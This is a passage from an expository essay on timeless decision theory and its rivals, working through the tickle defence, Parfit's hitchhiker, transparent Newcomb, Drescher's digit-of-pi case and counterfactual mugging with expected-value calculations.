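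Like the CDT agent in Newcomb's problem, the EDT agent in the soda problem also wants to commit in advance to a choice she would not otherwise make. Before she drinks, committing to vanilla is not evidence about which soda she will get, so she expects $501,000 from committing to vanilla and $500,000 from committing to chocolate. If she can't commit, she will eat chocolate after drinking the soda.

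### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells developed a reply in defense of EDT in 1984. The gene presumably makes people chew by making them want to chew. An agent who notices a craving for gum (the "tickle") has already learned that she probably has the gene. She learns nothing more about the gene from chewing, because the craving screens off the act from the gene. The only remaining consideration is that chewing protects her throat, so an EDT agent chews after all.

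Eells answered that even if she can't detect the craving, she can treat her own tentative decision as evidence, reconsider in light of it, and repeat this until her decision stops changing. Yudkowsky objects that her decision may never stop changing. More recently, Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, has defended the idea behind the tickle defence. Others had used mathematical models of deliberation to argue that agents can't break the correlation by introspection, but he argues that they can if one models rational deliberation properly.

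Eells thought that the same reasoning would lead an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky would like a version of EDT that chews gum and takes one box, but he points out that anyone who uses the tickle defence in only one of the problems has to say why. His treatment of Andy suggests a reason. Even complete knowledge of Andy's state at 7am would not screen off his choice from the contents of the box, whereas introspection may screen off chewing from the gene. If this is right, an EDT agent with good introspection could agree with TDT about both problems, and the chewing-gum problem would be an objection to EDT only when introspection fails.

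How often it fails is disputed. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on a chapter of Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, identifies two assumptions in the defence. One is that the gene works through a desire. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a gene that instead affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies that the agent is then choosing whether to *try* to smoke, and that trying is not evidence of the gene. The post accepts this reply.

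The post disagrees with Ahmed about the other assumption, that agents know their own desires. An agent might reliably maximise expected utility without knowing her own beliefs and desires, and she can't count on deliberation to reveal them. While she is only fairly confident that she will smoke, learning that she will is still bad news, and by the time she is certain, she has already decided.

The post then specifies a case that the tickle defence can't handle. The gene causes cancer and also causes a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Everyone else has at most a weak desire. The agent doesn't have the gene and would slightly prefer to smoke, but she can't tell how strong her desire is. Since every carrier smokes, abstaining would show that she lacks the gene, so EDT recommends abstaining. The post's author is not quite sure that the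 case is coherent. If it is, it also offers a simpler answer to Yudkowsky's question about how the correlation could survive. Carriers smoke because it is worth it to them, and EDT agents without the gene abstain, so the correlation doesn't require anyone to have a mutant decision theory.

A TDT agent in this position smokes. Her desires are part of the input to her computation, so she doesn't know whether she is running the computation of someone with a strong desire to smoke or a weak one, but neither output would alter her genes.

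### A gene for a decision procedure

Louie's gene already affects how he decides by selecting the computation he runs, and he still chews. A gene that damages the ability to reason is a harder case. *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes the objection that the question is then ill defined, because some strategies may not be open to the agent. TDT has the same difficulty, since it assumes that the agent's computation could return any of the outputs it compares and that she would act on the result.

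Another LessWrong post, *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, describes a case that seems to lie exactly between Newcomb's problem and the chewing gum problem. Most people who take both boxes have a certain gene, and one-boxers don't have it. Omega looks at the agent's DNA, without simulating anyone, and puts the million in box B if the gene is absent. The post notes that the diagram is the same as for the chewing gum problem, with the missing million in place of the abscess, but its author still expects most readers to take one box. The author suspects that we picture CGTA as causing a craving we could notice and override, while a gene for two-boxing might influence what we think of decision theory.

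Suppose that some people are TDT agents because of their genes. One commenter points out that a TDT agent then can't tell whether she has the two-boxing gene until she knows what TDT recommends. The gene for TDT is a two-boxing gene if TDT recommends taking both boxes, but not if it recommends taking one. Her decision therefore seems to determine which kind of gene she has.

Another commenter, who works the case out for UDT, argues that the answer depends on how Omega chose that gene, and the point also applies to TDT. If Omega picked a gene at random and it happens to be common among two-boxers, the agent's output has no influence on which gene Omega checks, so she should take both boxes. But Omega might instead look for whichever gene is most common among two-boxers. If TDT agents took both boxes, the search might lead to the gene for TDT, and they would all find box B empty. In this case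 the agent's computation affects the money through the search, so she should take one box.

The post's author could not see the difference, replying that the body reads CGTA just as reliably as Omega reads its gene. The two cases differ in what would have happened if TDT agents had chosen otherwise. CGTA would still have caused abscesses, but Omega's search might have turned up a different gene. The verdict on chewing gum therefore depends on a fact missing from the statistics, that nothing selected CGTA to cause abscesses *because* its carriers chew.

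*Did EDT get it right all along?*, a later post on the same forum, rejects this whole approach and holds that EDT is right about medical cases in general. It argues from a new thought experiment, the Coin Flip Creation problem, which is meant to have the same structure as the smoking lesion and in which taking one box is meant to be the winning choice. A defender of TDT can accept that one-boxing wins there but question whether the structure is the same, since two problems can show the same correlations even if the money depends on the output of the agent's computation in only one of them.

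## What the theory does with an observation

Andy could not see into box B, and Louie did not know whether he carried the gene. Neither had observed anything that depended on his own decision. TDT can give two different answers to an agent who has made such an observation, depending on how she uses the observation.

### Input and evidence

In TDT, an observation is both part of the input to the agent's computation and evidence. Gary Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) describes C as the act that a computation returns for the agent's present situation. The computation takes in everything she has observed, from which she can draw her causal diagram. A resident who sees a wet sidewalk therefore runs a different computation from one who sees a dry sidewalk, even if they think in exactly the same way, and one may put on boots and the other shoes. The wet sidewalk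 also raises the first resident's probability for rain from 20% to 50%, and she uses the new figure to decide whether boots are worth the trouble.

In ordinary life nobody needs to separate these roles, but the difference matters when somebody runs the agent's computation on an input that isn't true. Andy's copy, for example, heard an announcement that was not yet true. The announcement worked as an input because it let the experimenters find out what Andy would do on hearing it, but the copy would have been wrong to believe it.

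The input determines which output the agent is choosing, namely the act to return on seeing what she has seen. It does not determine what she should take as given while she compares the possible outputs. Her evidence bears on that question, which Yudkowsky's formula covers with the phrase "rest of universe".

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is stranded in the desert and will soon die of thirst. A driver pulls up who is extremely good at reading faces. Both are entirely selfish. The driver doesn't want to have to take her to small claims court, so he asks whether she can honestly say that she will pay him from a cash machine once they reach town. If she says yes and he sees that she is lying, he drives off without her. The price is $1,000 in the entry on Arbital, a reference website that Yudkowsky helped to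 set up, and $100 in the version Yudkowsky gave on LessWrong in July 2009.

Most people would pay because they had promised to. This traveller cares only about her life and her money, so she needs another reason. A CDT agent has no other reason to pay, because once she is in town, refusing can't put her back in the desert. An EDT agent can already see that she is in town, so paying would give her no further evidence that she was rescued. Each of them knows in the desert how she will reason later, so she can't honestly say she will pay, and she dies there.

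*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists the hitchhiker among the problems that TDT solves. The solution depends on the arrows from C, the output of the computation that the traveller runs when she is in town and owes the driver $100. One arrow leads from C to what she does at the cash machine, and another leads to the forecast she made in the desert of what she would do in town. The Alignment Forum entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* explains this second link for an FDT agent, who has a model of her own future decision procedure and runs it while she talks to the driver. Further arrows lead from her forecast to her face, then to the driver's decision, and then to whether she reaches town, so the fact that she is in town is downstream of C.

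Suppose that her life is worth $1,000,000 to her and that the driver is right 99% of the time, whichever way she is going to choose. She is now in town. She could hold that fact fixed and compare the two outputs:

- Pay: $1,000,000 − $100 = $999,900
- Refuse: $1,000,000

Refusing saves her $100. Alternatively, she could use what she has observed only to learn background facts, meaning facts that don't depend on C. She knows that a driver came along, that his car had enough fuel and that he reads faces well. She then sets C and recomputes everything downstream of it, including whether she is in town at all:

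- Pay: 0.99 × $999,900 + 0.01 × $0 = $989,901
- Refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,000

Now she pays, and she would do so even if the driver were right only slightly more than half the time.

Recomputing follows Pearl's recipe for questions about what would have happened. You use what you observed to learn what you can about the background, set the variable you are asking about, and work forward again. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* uses a well-known pair of sentences to show how this differs from holding an observation fixed. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is true because we know that Kennedy died of gunshot wounds and hold that fixed. To judge "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have", we have to recompute the day's events without Oswald's shots, and Kennedy might survive. The traveller who refuses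 holds her rescue fixed, as we hold Kennedy's death fixed in the first sentence.

### A full box in view

In Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, the agent can see into both boxes. Omega puts the million in box B if and only if it predicts that she would take only box B on seeing it full. The rule has to specify what she sees because some agent might take both boxes if B is full and only B if it is empty. Omega could not follow a rule of filling B exactly when that agent takes it alone. Omega's good record covers only people who saw a full box. Some of those who saw an empty box were indignant, and there is no way to check what they would have done if it had been full.

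Our agent looks at box B and sees the million. A CDT agent takes both boxes, as she always does. An EDT agent also takes both, because she can already see the money and taking only one box would give her no further evidence that it is there. Because she would take both, she rarely sees a full box. Arbital offers the problem as a counterexample to the common view that CDT and EDT disagree on problems of this kind and that EDT always recommends the choice made by agents who get rich.

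For a TDT agent, C is her output on the input "box B is full". Omega's prediction is downstream of C, and so are the contents of the box and what she sees in it. If she holds the full box fixed, she gets $1,001,000 for taking both boxes and $1,000,000 for taking one. Suppose instead that she recomputes, that Omega is right 99% of the time, and that she takes both boxes whenever B turns out to be empty:

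- Box B alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Here we have to distinguish the input from the evidence. Her choice on seeing an empty box comes from a different computation, because the input is different, so setting C doesn't change it. If C is "both boxes", the real agent will usually never run the computation that returns C, because Omega works out that she would take both if box B were full, and leaves it empty. She finds only $1,000, and loses a million dollars because of what she would have done with an input she never received.

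Arbital agrees that a TDT agent who updates takes only box B here and also pays the driver, but adds that she does not get the best result on every problem of this kind. She gets the best result in these two because what she sees depends on her own output. When it doesn't, recomputing changes nothing. The resident's choice of footwear has no effect on the sidewalk, so when she supposes that she puts on shoes and works forward, the sidewalk is still wet and the chance of rain is still 50%. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's choice has no effect on how the coin landed, so recomputing leaves it on tails.

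An observation can depend on the agent's choice and still be evidence about things that don't. Arbital describes a trick that Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota noticed. The agent has until the end of the day to choose, and she resolves to take box B alone if and only if the S&P 500 closes higher. If she then sees that box B is full, she can infer that the index will rise, and she should buy call options at once. The inference is sound if Omega predicts well enough. But she would be wrong to think that taking box B alone could push the market up.

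### Does TDT recompute?

One LessWrong commenter argues that a TDT agent in town has already updated on her rescue, so the only effect of paying that she can see is the loss of the money. The commenter had found no definition of TDT formal enough to settle whether she pays, but held that only an agent who doesn't update gets either the hitchhiker or counterfactual mugging right, and that such an agent gets both right. Another commenter replied that the two problems differ, because a traveller who is set on refusing never reaches town to do it, whereas anyone can refuse Omega. The answer to this was that if the driver errs even once in 10^100 trips, a traveller who finds herself in town can coherently suppose that she is going to refuse and that he erred on this trip.

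This argument is right about an agent who updates and then holds her observation fixed. If the driver is infallible, "in town and refusing" has probability zero, so she can't condition on it, but any chance of error lets her condition on it, and she keeps her $100. The argument overlooks an agent who learns from her observation and then recomputes it. That agent pays the driver because her rescue is downstream of C. This gives her no reason to pay Omega, because the coin isn't downstream of C.

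There is fairly good evidence that Yudkowsky had recomputing in mind. In a comment to Wei Dai, he used the example of the hitchhiker and wrote that the traveller, having observed that she is safe, will still compute that the driver would not have picked her up if her computation had returned a refusal. The full version of the formula in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* also supports this reading. It uses the probability, given the rest of the universe, that a certain output *would lead to* a certain outcome, which is the kind of probability that Pearl's recipe calculates. But the steps used above are a reconstruction, because Yudkowsky does not set them out. They work only if "rest of universe" leaves out everything downstream of C, and he does not say that it does. TDT's successor also lacked an exact definition. *operationalizing fdt*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tries to define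 the operation of setting a logical fact, using the hitchhiker as its example.

### Drescher's digit of pi

An agent who recomputes what is downstream of her choice needs to know what is downstream. Drescher asked Yudkowsky what it means for one computation to depend on another. Yudkowsky answered that computation D depends on computation C if, given what we know so far, supposing that C has a particular output lets us infer something new about D's output. Drescher thought this definition might be a serious flaw, and Yudkowsky encouraged him to post his example.

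It is a version of the problem with transparent boxes. The predictor has an infallible simulator, which reports whether the player takes box B alone on seeing the million. It also picks a ridiculously large number i at random and computes whether the ith digit of pi is zero. The player knows i but can't work out the digit, so she gives zero a probability of 10%. The predictor then fills box B if exactly one of two things is true: the simulated player took box B alone, or the digit is zero. (Logicians call this "exclusive or", or "xor".)

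| On seeing a full box, the player takes | Digit is not zero (90%) | Digit is zero (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Box B alone | B is full | B is empty |
| Both boxes | B is empty | B is full |

Once the player sees a full box, she can reason that the digit is zero if she takes both boxes and nonzero if she takes box B alone. By Yudkowsky's test, the digit depends on her choice. If she badly wants it to be zero, then under TDT she should take both boxes to make it zero. Drescher considers this plainly wrong, because nobody has a choice about a digit of pi.

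It seems even worse than he says, because the player doesn't need to care about the digit. When she supposes that she takes both boxes, the prediction and the digit change together, the box stays full, and she gets $1,000 more. She has recomputed everything that passes the test for dependence, yet she gets the same result as if she had held the full box fixed.

Drescher defends taking one box by imagining many players, each with a different i. Of 1,000 players who take box B alone on seeing it full, about 900 find the million, and about 100 have a digit that is zero. Of 1,000 who take both, about 100 find the million, and about 100 have a zero. The policy therefore greatly changes how many players find the million, but not how many have a zero. One commenter objected that every player who sees the million and takes both boxes has a zero, so by taking both she seems to be choosing to be one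 of them. With an infallible Omega and no digit, she could not choose this, because nobody who takes both boxes would ever see a full one. Here such players exist, and they do best of all. Drescher replied that she is not choosing to be one of them if the box would probably have been empty had she taken both. This seems the right answer, but it relies on recomputing whether the box is full while holding the digit fixed, which Yudkowsky's test for dependence doesn't allow.

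In effect, Drescher's predictor is 90% accurate, and the digit of pi determines when it errs. The hitchhiker's driver makes mistakes too, so the traveller faces a milder form of the same problem. If a player recomputes after seeing the full box, the probability she gives to the digit being zero depends on how likely she thought she was to take box B alone. If she gave herself an even chance, the probability of a zero is still 10%, so taking box B alone is worth $900,100 and taking both is worth $101,000. But if she was almost sure that she would take both boxes, the full box tells her that the digit is almost certainly zero. If she holds that fixed and supposes that she takes box B alone, she concludes that the box would be empty, so she takes both. Her answer switches when she gives herself about a 10% chance of taking box B alone. To get a stable answer, she has to keep the probability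 of a zero at 10% and ignore whatever she learns about the digit through a guess at her own choice.

Yudkowsky gave a harder example of this in the same exchange. An agent has to pick red or green, and learns that a simulation of her, given this same information, picked the wrong colour and was shot. Whichever colour she leans towards, she infers that the other is right. Her choice can't alter which colour is right, but every change of mind changes what she believes about it. Yudkowsky thinks the problem should stay unsolvable, while Drescher would call the two options equally bad and toss a coin. Yudkowsky admitted that he was not entirely clear how to reconcile the problem with TDT.

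### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky accepted that Drescher had found an unfinished part of the theory, and he saw two ways to finish it. He preferred to treat a mathematical fact differently depending on whether the agent has deduced it or observed it. The player learned that exactly one of the two conditions is true by looking in a box, not by proving it, so she should draw one arrow from the simulator to the contents of the box and another from the digit to the contents. When she sets C, the change affects the simulator and, through it, the box, but not the digit. This gives the answer that both men wanted.

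Drescher doubted that the distinction would hold. An agent might learn that a conjecture is true by reading a theorem prover's output on a screen. He thought TDT had to count this as learning by mathematics rather than by observation, or it would make even worse errors. But then the predictor could simulate the universe, prove mathematically that there is a million in the box, and tell the player while she keeps her eyes shut. She would have the same information as before, but TDT could no longer represent it in the diagram as something she had seen.

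In response, Yudkowsky proposed that whenever the agent's computation finishes running somewhere in her model of the physical world, she should draw a boundary around the result and let it influence other things only through its physical effects. Otherwise, he wrote, her decision ends up correlated with "the price of fish" through "the magic of xor". This rule looked a bit ad hoc to him, but it also dealt with another case, in which Omega tells the agent that she and Agent X make the same choice in the prisoner's dilemma. X may be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and Omega may have run her computation, looked at the paper and noticed that they match. If so, cooperating would not change what is on the paper. If she can instead compare her code with X's and see that the outputs must match before anyone has run either, her choice determines what X does. Other commenters objected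 that Omega's report rules out every outcome in which the two choices differ, so she should cooperate however the match arose.

Drescher's last worry was that the rule is circular. The agent has to know which facts depend on her decision before she can draw the arrows, but she needs the arrows to find that out. Yudkowsky answered that logical inference runs in both directions, while causation runs in only one. He said the agent should do her mathematical reasoning first, build her picture of the physical world on top of it, and keep in the physical part anything she learned by observing the effects of her own decision. He said he could hope that this was a special case of something more elegant, "but it would only be hope."

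His other idea was to work out which mathematical facts make other mathematical facts true, so that an agent could say what would change if one of them were different. Drescher was not sure that this is coherent. He also asked why anyone who had such a method would use it only to find the arrows for a causal diagram, when they could apply it to the whole problem and ask whether taking one box would, as a matter of mathematics, put the million in it. Wei Dai replied that this was basically the approach he had taken in the first version of his own theory.

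## Why the theory refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging

The agent in counterfactual mugging lacks the traveller's reason for paying the driver, because how the coin landed does not depend on what the agent chooses.

In Nesov's telling, Omega tosses a fair coin, tells the agent that it landed tails, and asks her for $100. On heads, Omega would have given her $10,000 if it predicted that she would pay on tails. Omega is always honest, and it can predict her answer even if it never asks. She learns of the game only after the toss, so she has had no chance to commit in advance. Her choice will change nothing else in the world.

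Nesov's postscript removes two easy reasons for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, so she has no reputation to protect. She also can't justify paying by pointing to another version of herself who receives $10,000, because the coin is deterministic. Even if reality has many branches, as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics holds, the coin lands tails in almost all of them, and she doesn't care about the rest.

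(Yudkowsky and Dai swap the sides of the coin, so that Omega asks for money on heads. The sums vary too, and Yudkowsky's are $1,000 and $1,000,000. Here Omega always asks on tails, and the sums are Nesov's unless the text gives others.)

### Before and after the toss

Before the toss, an agent who knew about the game could compare two policies:

- Pay if asked: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
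- Refuse if asked: $0

Once she knows that the coin has landed tails, she compares two acts:

- Pay: −$100
- Refuse: $0

Nesov notes that an agent who had heard about the game in time could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if she ever refused Omega's request. If the coin landed tails, she would then hand over $100 to avoid losing $1,000, and Omega would foresee this. According to LessWrong's wiki entry on the problem, people generally agree that an agent who can commit herself in advance should do so, and disagree only about what an agent who hasn't committed should do.

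The advantage of paying doesn't depend on a fair coin or a perfect predictor. Let p be the probability of tails, c the amount Omega asks for, r the reward, and q the probability that Omega predicts correctly, whichever way the agent would choose. The two policies are then worth:

- Pay if asked: (1 − p) × q × r − p × c
- Refuse if asked: (1 − p) × (1 − q) × r

The second amount can be above zero because Omega sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer. Subtracting it from the first shows that the policy of paying is better when

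(1 − p)(2q − 1)r > pc

With a fair coin and Nesov's sums, this requires q to be above 0.505, so Omega needs to be only slightly better than chance. With Yudkowsky's sums, the threshold falls to 0.5005, the same as for taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Paying can also be worthwhile when the coin is very unfair. If Omega never errs and the coin lands tails 99 times in 100, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.01 × $10,000 − 0.99 × $100 = $1.

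An agent who has seen the coin land tails sets p to 1. The left side of the inequality is then zero, however accurate Omega is and however large the reward. She would not pay $100, or even one cent, if Omega offered a billion dollars on heads.

### The calculation with the coin known

Let C be the output of the agent's computation on the input "the coin landed tails and Omega is asking for $100". One arrow leads from C to her act when Omega asks, and another leads to Omega's prediction, but none leads to the coin. Her payoff depends on the coin, on the prediction if the coin lands heads, and on her act if it lands tails.

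She follows the same procedure that made the traveller pay. She learns the background facts from her observation, including that the coin landed tails. She then supposes that C is "pay" and recomputes everything downstream of C. Omega's prediction becomes "she would pay" and her act becomes paying, but the coin is still tails, so she loses $100. When she supposes instead that C is "refuse", the prediction and the act change, the coin is still tails, and she loses nothing, so she refuses.

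The arrow from C to the prediction, which earned Andy his million in Newcomb's problem, is still in the diagram. The agent can agree that her output determines what Omega would have predicted. But Omega acts on the prediction only if the coin lands heads, and she now gives heads a probability of zero, so this influence is worth nothing to her.

The wiki entry calls TDT's answer to the problem "undefined". This is partly right, because Yudkowsky never said exactly what belongs in the "rest of universe" that the agent takes as given. But the omission matters much less here than it did for the hitchhiker, because the agent refuses to pay whether she holds her observation fixed or recomputes whatever depends on her output. With this diagram, she would pay only if she left the result of the toss out of what she takes as given, which would mean no longer updating on it.

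According to the same entry, Yudkowsky argues that she should pay if Omega makes such offers regularly, because paying improves her chances in the next round. The entry adds that CDT seems to recommend the same. But Nesov's agent will have no next round, and a CDT agent might gain nothing by paying even if there were one. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper shows this for repeated plays of Newcomb's problem, where taking one box now helps a CDT agent later only if the predictor relies on her past choices. If the predictor is just as accurate about people who suddenly change their behaviour, her past choices make no difference. A TDT agent has a better reason to pay in a series of games if the same computation answers Omega each time, because its output then also determines the predictions in rounds where the coin has not yet been tossed.

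### Armstrong's two diagrams

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong tried on LessWrong to find exactly where "naive TDT" goes wrong. He used a cost of $1,000 and a reward of $1,000,000, and drew the problem twice, once with the result of the coin flip unknown and once with it known.

In his first diagram, the agent's decision algorithm feeds both her real decision and Omega's simulation of it. The coin has a node of its own, which gives heads or tails with equal probability. Another node always reads "tails", whatever the coin did, because even on heads Omega has to predict how she would respond to hearing "tails". Most of these nodes only pass on what they receive, so Armstrong removed them. He was left with the coin, the algorithm and the money:

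| Output of the algorithm | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give $1,000 on tails | +$1,000,000 | −$1,000 |
| Don't give $1,000 on tails | $0 | $0 |

If both outcomes are equally likely, the first row has an expected value of $499,500 and the second has an expected value of zero, so the agent should give. Armstrong adds that this holds as long as extra money doesn't lose its value to her too quickly.

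The second diagram is the same except that the coin now reads "tails". Only the right-hand column remains, and giving only loses $1,000. Armstrong saw nothing in this diagram to suggest that refusing was wrong.

He concluded that the fault is updating on information, and that this vindicates the instinct behind updateless decision theory. Once the agent receives new information, she no longer wants to do what she would earlier have wanted herself to do in that situation. His two diagrams support the diagnosis well. They have the same arrows, and the agent sets the same node in each. They differ only in the probability of heads, which drops from one half to zero and so changes the expected result of paying from a gain of $499,500 to a loss of $1,000.

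*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion in a formal framework. An agent acts as she would ideally have committed herself to act only if she chooses her decision rule instead of a single decision and stops conditioning on what she has observed. A TDT agent does something like the first when she sets the output of her computation wherever it is run, but she still conditions on her observations.

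Armstrong was also dissatisfied with the diagrams because they don't represent what the agent knows about the situation. When she learns how the coin landed, they record "tails" as a fact about the universe rather than about her knowledge at that moment. He suspected that the model might have to include her knowledge explicitly. He also noticed that the answer may depend on how Omega makes its prediction. If Omega simulates her, and she can't tell whether she is the simulation, then hearing "tails" doesn't establish that the real coin landed tails. With Nesov's sums and an infallible Omega, she should pay if she gives heads a probability of more than 1 in 101 and cares about the money of the agent outside the simulation. Her refusal therefore depends on being almost certain that the coin landed tails.

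One commenter doubted that the theory was inconsistent, because its answer could depend on the order of events. Omega might explain the game and find out whether the agent would pay before revealing the coin, or it might reveal the coin first. These situations have different diagrams, so TDT can consistently give different answers. This is true, and it means that a TDT agent who has to give a binding answer before she sees the coin will agree to pay. But if she can reconsider after seeing it, she will refuse, and Omega will have known that she would.

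### The same problem without an Omega

Counterfactual mugging can look like a trick because it involves an all-knowing stranger who demands money. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that it calls equivalent to the mugging. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability that the card is High, and Alice loses the square of that probability in dollars. Bob can't see the card unless Alice shows it, but he knows very well how she thinks.

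Suppose Alice draws a Low card. If she shows it, Bob assigns zero probability to its being High, and she loses nothing. If she always hides her card, he can only say 50%, and hiding this one costs her $0.25. A TDT agent who has seen the Low card therefore shows it, because her choice can't alter which card she drew. But Bob knows she would show a Low card, so when she hides a High card, he is certain that it is High, and she loses a dollar.

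| | Low card | High card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice shows only Low cards | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Alice never shows her card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

The Low card corresponds to tails. Keeping it secret costs Alice a quarter and benefits her only in deals where she draws the other card. Scott Garrabrant, who devised the game, prefers it to Nesov's problem because Alice creates the situation herself by wanting to keep a secret, without anyone setting a trap for her. The game also makes it harder to dismiss counterfactual mugging as a fantasy about perfect predictors, since people often have to consider what their silence on one occasion would reveal if they were open on another.

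### What Yudkowsky said was missing

In July 2009, Yudkowsky listed counterfactual mugging among his unsolved problems, but claimed that TDT already gave reflectively consistent answers to Newcomb's problem, Parfit's hitchhiker and the prisoner's dilemma. One reader had been sure that TDT dealt with counterfactual mugging too, and was surprised to see it on the list.

His list included another gap that is easy to confuse with this one. He wrote that TDT worked when the other party's decision depended only on the agent's own choice, but could run into an endless regress if each party's decision depended on *how* the other's decision depended on it. Counterfactual mugging involves no such regress, because Omega's payment on heads depends only on whether the agent would pay on tails.

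Timeless decision theory refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging because the agent already knows how the coin landed when she chooses. Yudkowsky had an informal argument for paying. To turn it into an algorithm, he needed a formal way to make a decision in one state of knowledge depend on the decision she would make in another, using the probabilities that events had before she learned how they turned out. Setting a computation node does not provide this, because it leaves her beliefs about the toss unchanged.

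### An agent who would rewrite herself

Yudkowsky said that paying is the consistent answer because an agent who expects such problems will change herself into one who pays. Suppose a TDT agent learns in the morning that Omega will toss its coin at noon, and she can rewrite her own decision procedure. If she leaves it alone, she will refuse to pay on tails. Omega will know this, so her expected payoff is $0. If she rewrites it so that she will pay when asked, her expected payoff is $4,950. Heads still has a probability of one half, and her choice now affects what Omega will predict, so TDT favours the rewrite. She would make the change even if it cost her $4,900. TDT is therefore reflectively inconsistent here, as CDT is in Newcomb's problem.

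Nesov's agent hears of the game too late to resolve in advance to pay, but she could have made a general resolution without foreseeing the game in detail. In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky imagines Reena, a CDT agent who may find herself in the middle of a Newcomb-like problem without warning. She can't commit herself to a particular choice in a problem she hasn't heard of, so she resolves to act in any such problem as she would have committed herself to act if she had known of it beforehand. A TDT agent has a similar reason to resolve in advance to pay anyone like Omega. If she thinks she has one chance in a million of meeting it, the resolution is worth about half a cent, which is enough if resolving is free.

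How the agent wants to rewrite herself depends on what else she might meet. A writer on LessWrong invented No-mega, who is as honest and accurate as Omega but gives $10,000 only to people who would have refused Omega's request. Before she knows which of them she will meet, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 if it is Omega, and refusing is worth $10,000 if it is No-mega. Paying is the better policy only if she gives No-mega a probability below about 33%. TDT is therefore reflectively inconsistent for an agent who expects to meet Omega, but perhaps not for one who thinks No-mega is just as likely.

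Changing one's mind after learning something is not *dynamically* inconsistent under Yudkowsky's definition, which applies to agents who would prefer different commitments at different times without having learned anything in between. This agent has learned that the coin landed tails. Reflective inconsistency is a broader notion, and she shows it in the morning, when she wishes for a different procedure although she has learned nothing about the coin.

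### Whether the problem is one that TDT claims to solve

Reflective inconsistency doesn't always count against a theory. An agent who expects to meet someone who rewards only choices made by alphabetical order would be wise to rewrite herself to choose that way, but Yudkowsky doesn't think this makes her old procedure defective. He needs a way to separate problems of this kind from problems where a poor result shows a flaw in the agent.

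Yudkowsky calls a problem "decision-determined" if its outcome depends on the agent only through what sort of choice she makes. The mechanism that sets the outcome may toss coins or respond to her choice before she makes it, as Omega does when it fills box B, but it may not respond to her genes, her name or the way she reaches her decisions. In a narrower class, the "action-determined" problems, the mechanism may respond only to acts she has already performed, and no agent can outperform a CDT agent. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, and a CDT agent does badly on it.

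Yudkowsky illustrates success on the wider class with an agent called Gloria, who knows the mechanism of whatever problem she faces. For each sort of choice she could make, she works out the probabilities of its outcomes, and she makes the choice with the highest expected utility. On decision-determined problems, nobody can systematically do better than Gloria, and she never wishes she had a different procedure. Yudkowsky claims that a TDT agent with full knowledge of a decision-determined problem will choose as Gloria does.

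Counterfactual mugging looks like a problem of this sort. Omega responds only to whether the agent would pay on tails, not to her reasons. Gloria would see that paying leads to an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $10,000, and she would pay. If the problem belongs to the class, Yudkowsky's claim is false, since a TDT agent refuses.

Read literally, the paper's definition of the problems TDT should handle excludes counterfactual mugging. It allows payoffs to depend only on decisions that the agent "does definitely face" at some point in the problem. When the coin lands heads, Omega pays according to a decision that the agent never faces. TDT can therefore fail here without contradicting the paper's claims.

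Yudkowsky adopts the restriction because he wants to say that a decision-determined problem uses no more information about the agent than an action-determined one, because the agent's actual choices determine the outcome in both. The restriction also excludes No-mega, who rewards people for what they would have done in a game they were never playing. It would be odd to call someone irrational for missing out on such a reward.

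Taken strictly, though, the restriction also excludes problems that Yudkowsky plainly wants to include. A traveller who would refuse to pay never reaches the cash machine, so she doesn't definitely face the decision the driver is trying to predict. Yet Yudkowsky presents the hitchhiker as the best intuitive reason for caring about such problems, and he implies that Gloria could handle it if the driver were an ideal predictor. The version of Newcomb's problem with a visible million has the same feature, because someone who would take both boxes on seeing the million may never see it. Yudkowsky says of this version that an agent following any reflectively consistent theory would pass up the extra thousand.

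If we relax the rule to cover any decision that the agent *might* face during the problem, it includes the hitchhiker and the visible million and still excludes No-mega, but it also includes counterfactual mugging, where she faces the decision half the time. To exclude counterfactual mugging again, we could require that an agent who chooses well is certain to face the decision. If the driver is infallible, a traveller who would pay always reaches town, whereas an agent who would pay Omega is asked only if the coin lands tails. The wiki entry makes a related distinction between problems where the benefit goes to the agent in her present situation and those where it goes to other possible versions of her.

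In Newcomb's problem Omega responds to a choice the agent makes, while in counterfactual mugging it can respond to a choice she never has to make. Yudkowsky's argument that Newcomb's problem is fair gives no reason to think this difference affects fairness, because it relies on Omega treating everyone who makes the same choice alike, which Omega also does in counterfactual mugging. If a CDT agent can't excuse her empty box by saying that Omega responded to a choice she had not yet made, a TDT agent needs a further argument to excuse her $0 by saying that Omega responded to a choice she never had to make.

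## Attempts to make the theory pay while it still updates

A way to make a TDT agent pay Omega without giving up updating would be convenient, because updating serves her well almost everywhere else. One could change what she does before the toss, what she thinks she has learned from hearing "tails", what her diagram contains, or what she wants.

### Rewriting oneself before the toss

A TDT agent who learns in the morning of a toss at noon will modify herself so that she pays if the coin lands tails. This solves the problem for future tosses, but not for the agent Nesov described, who had made no such change before Omega came to her with the coin already on tails.

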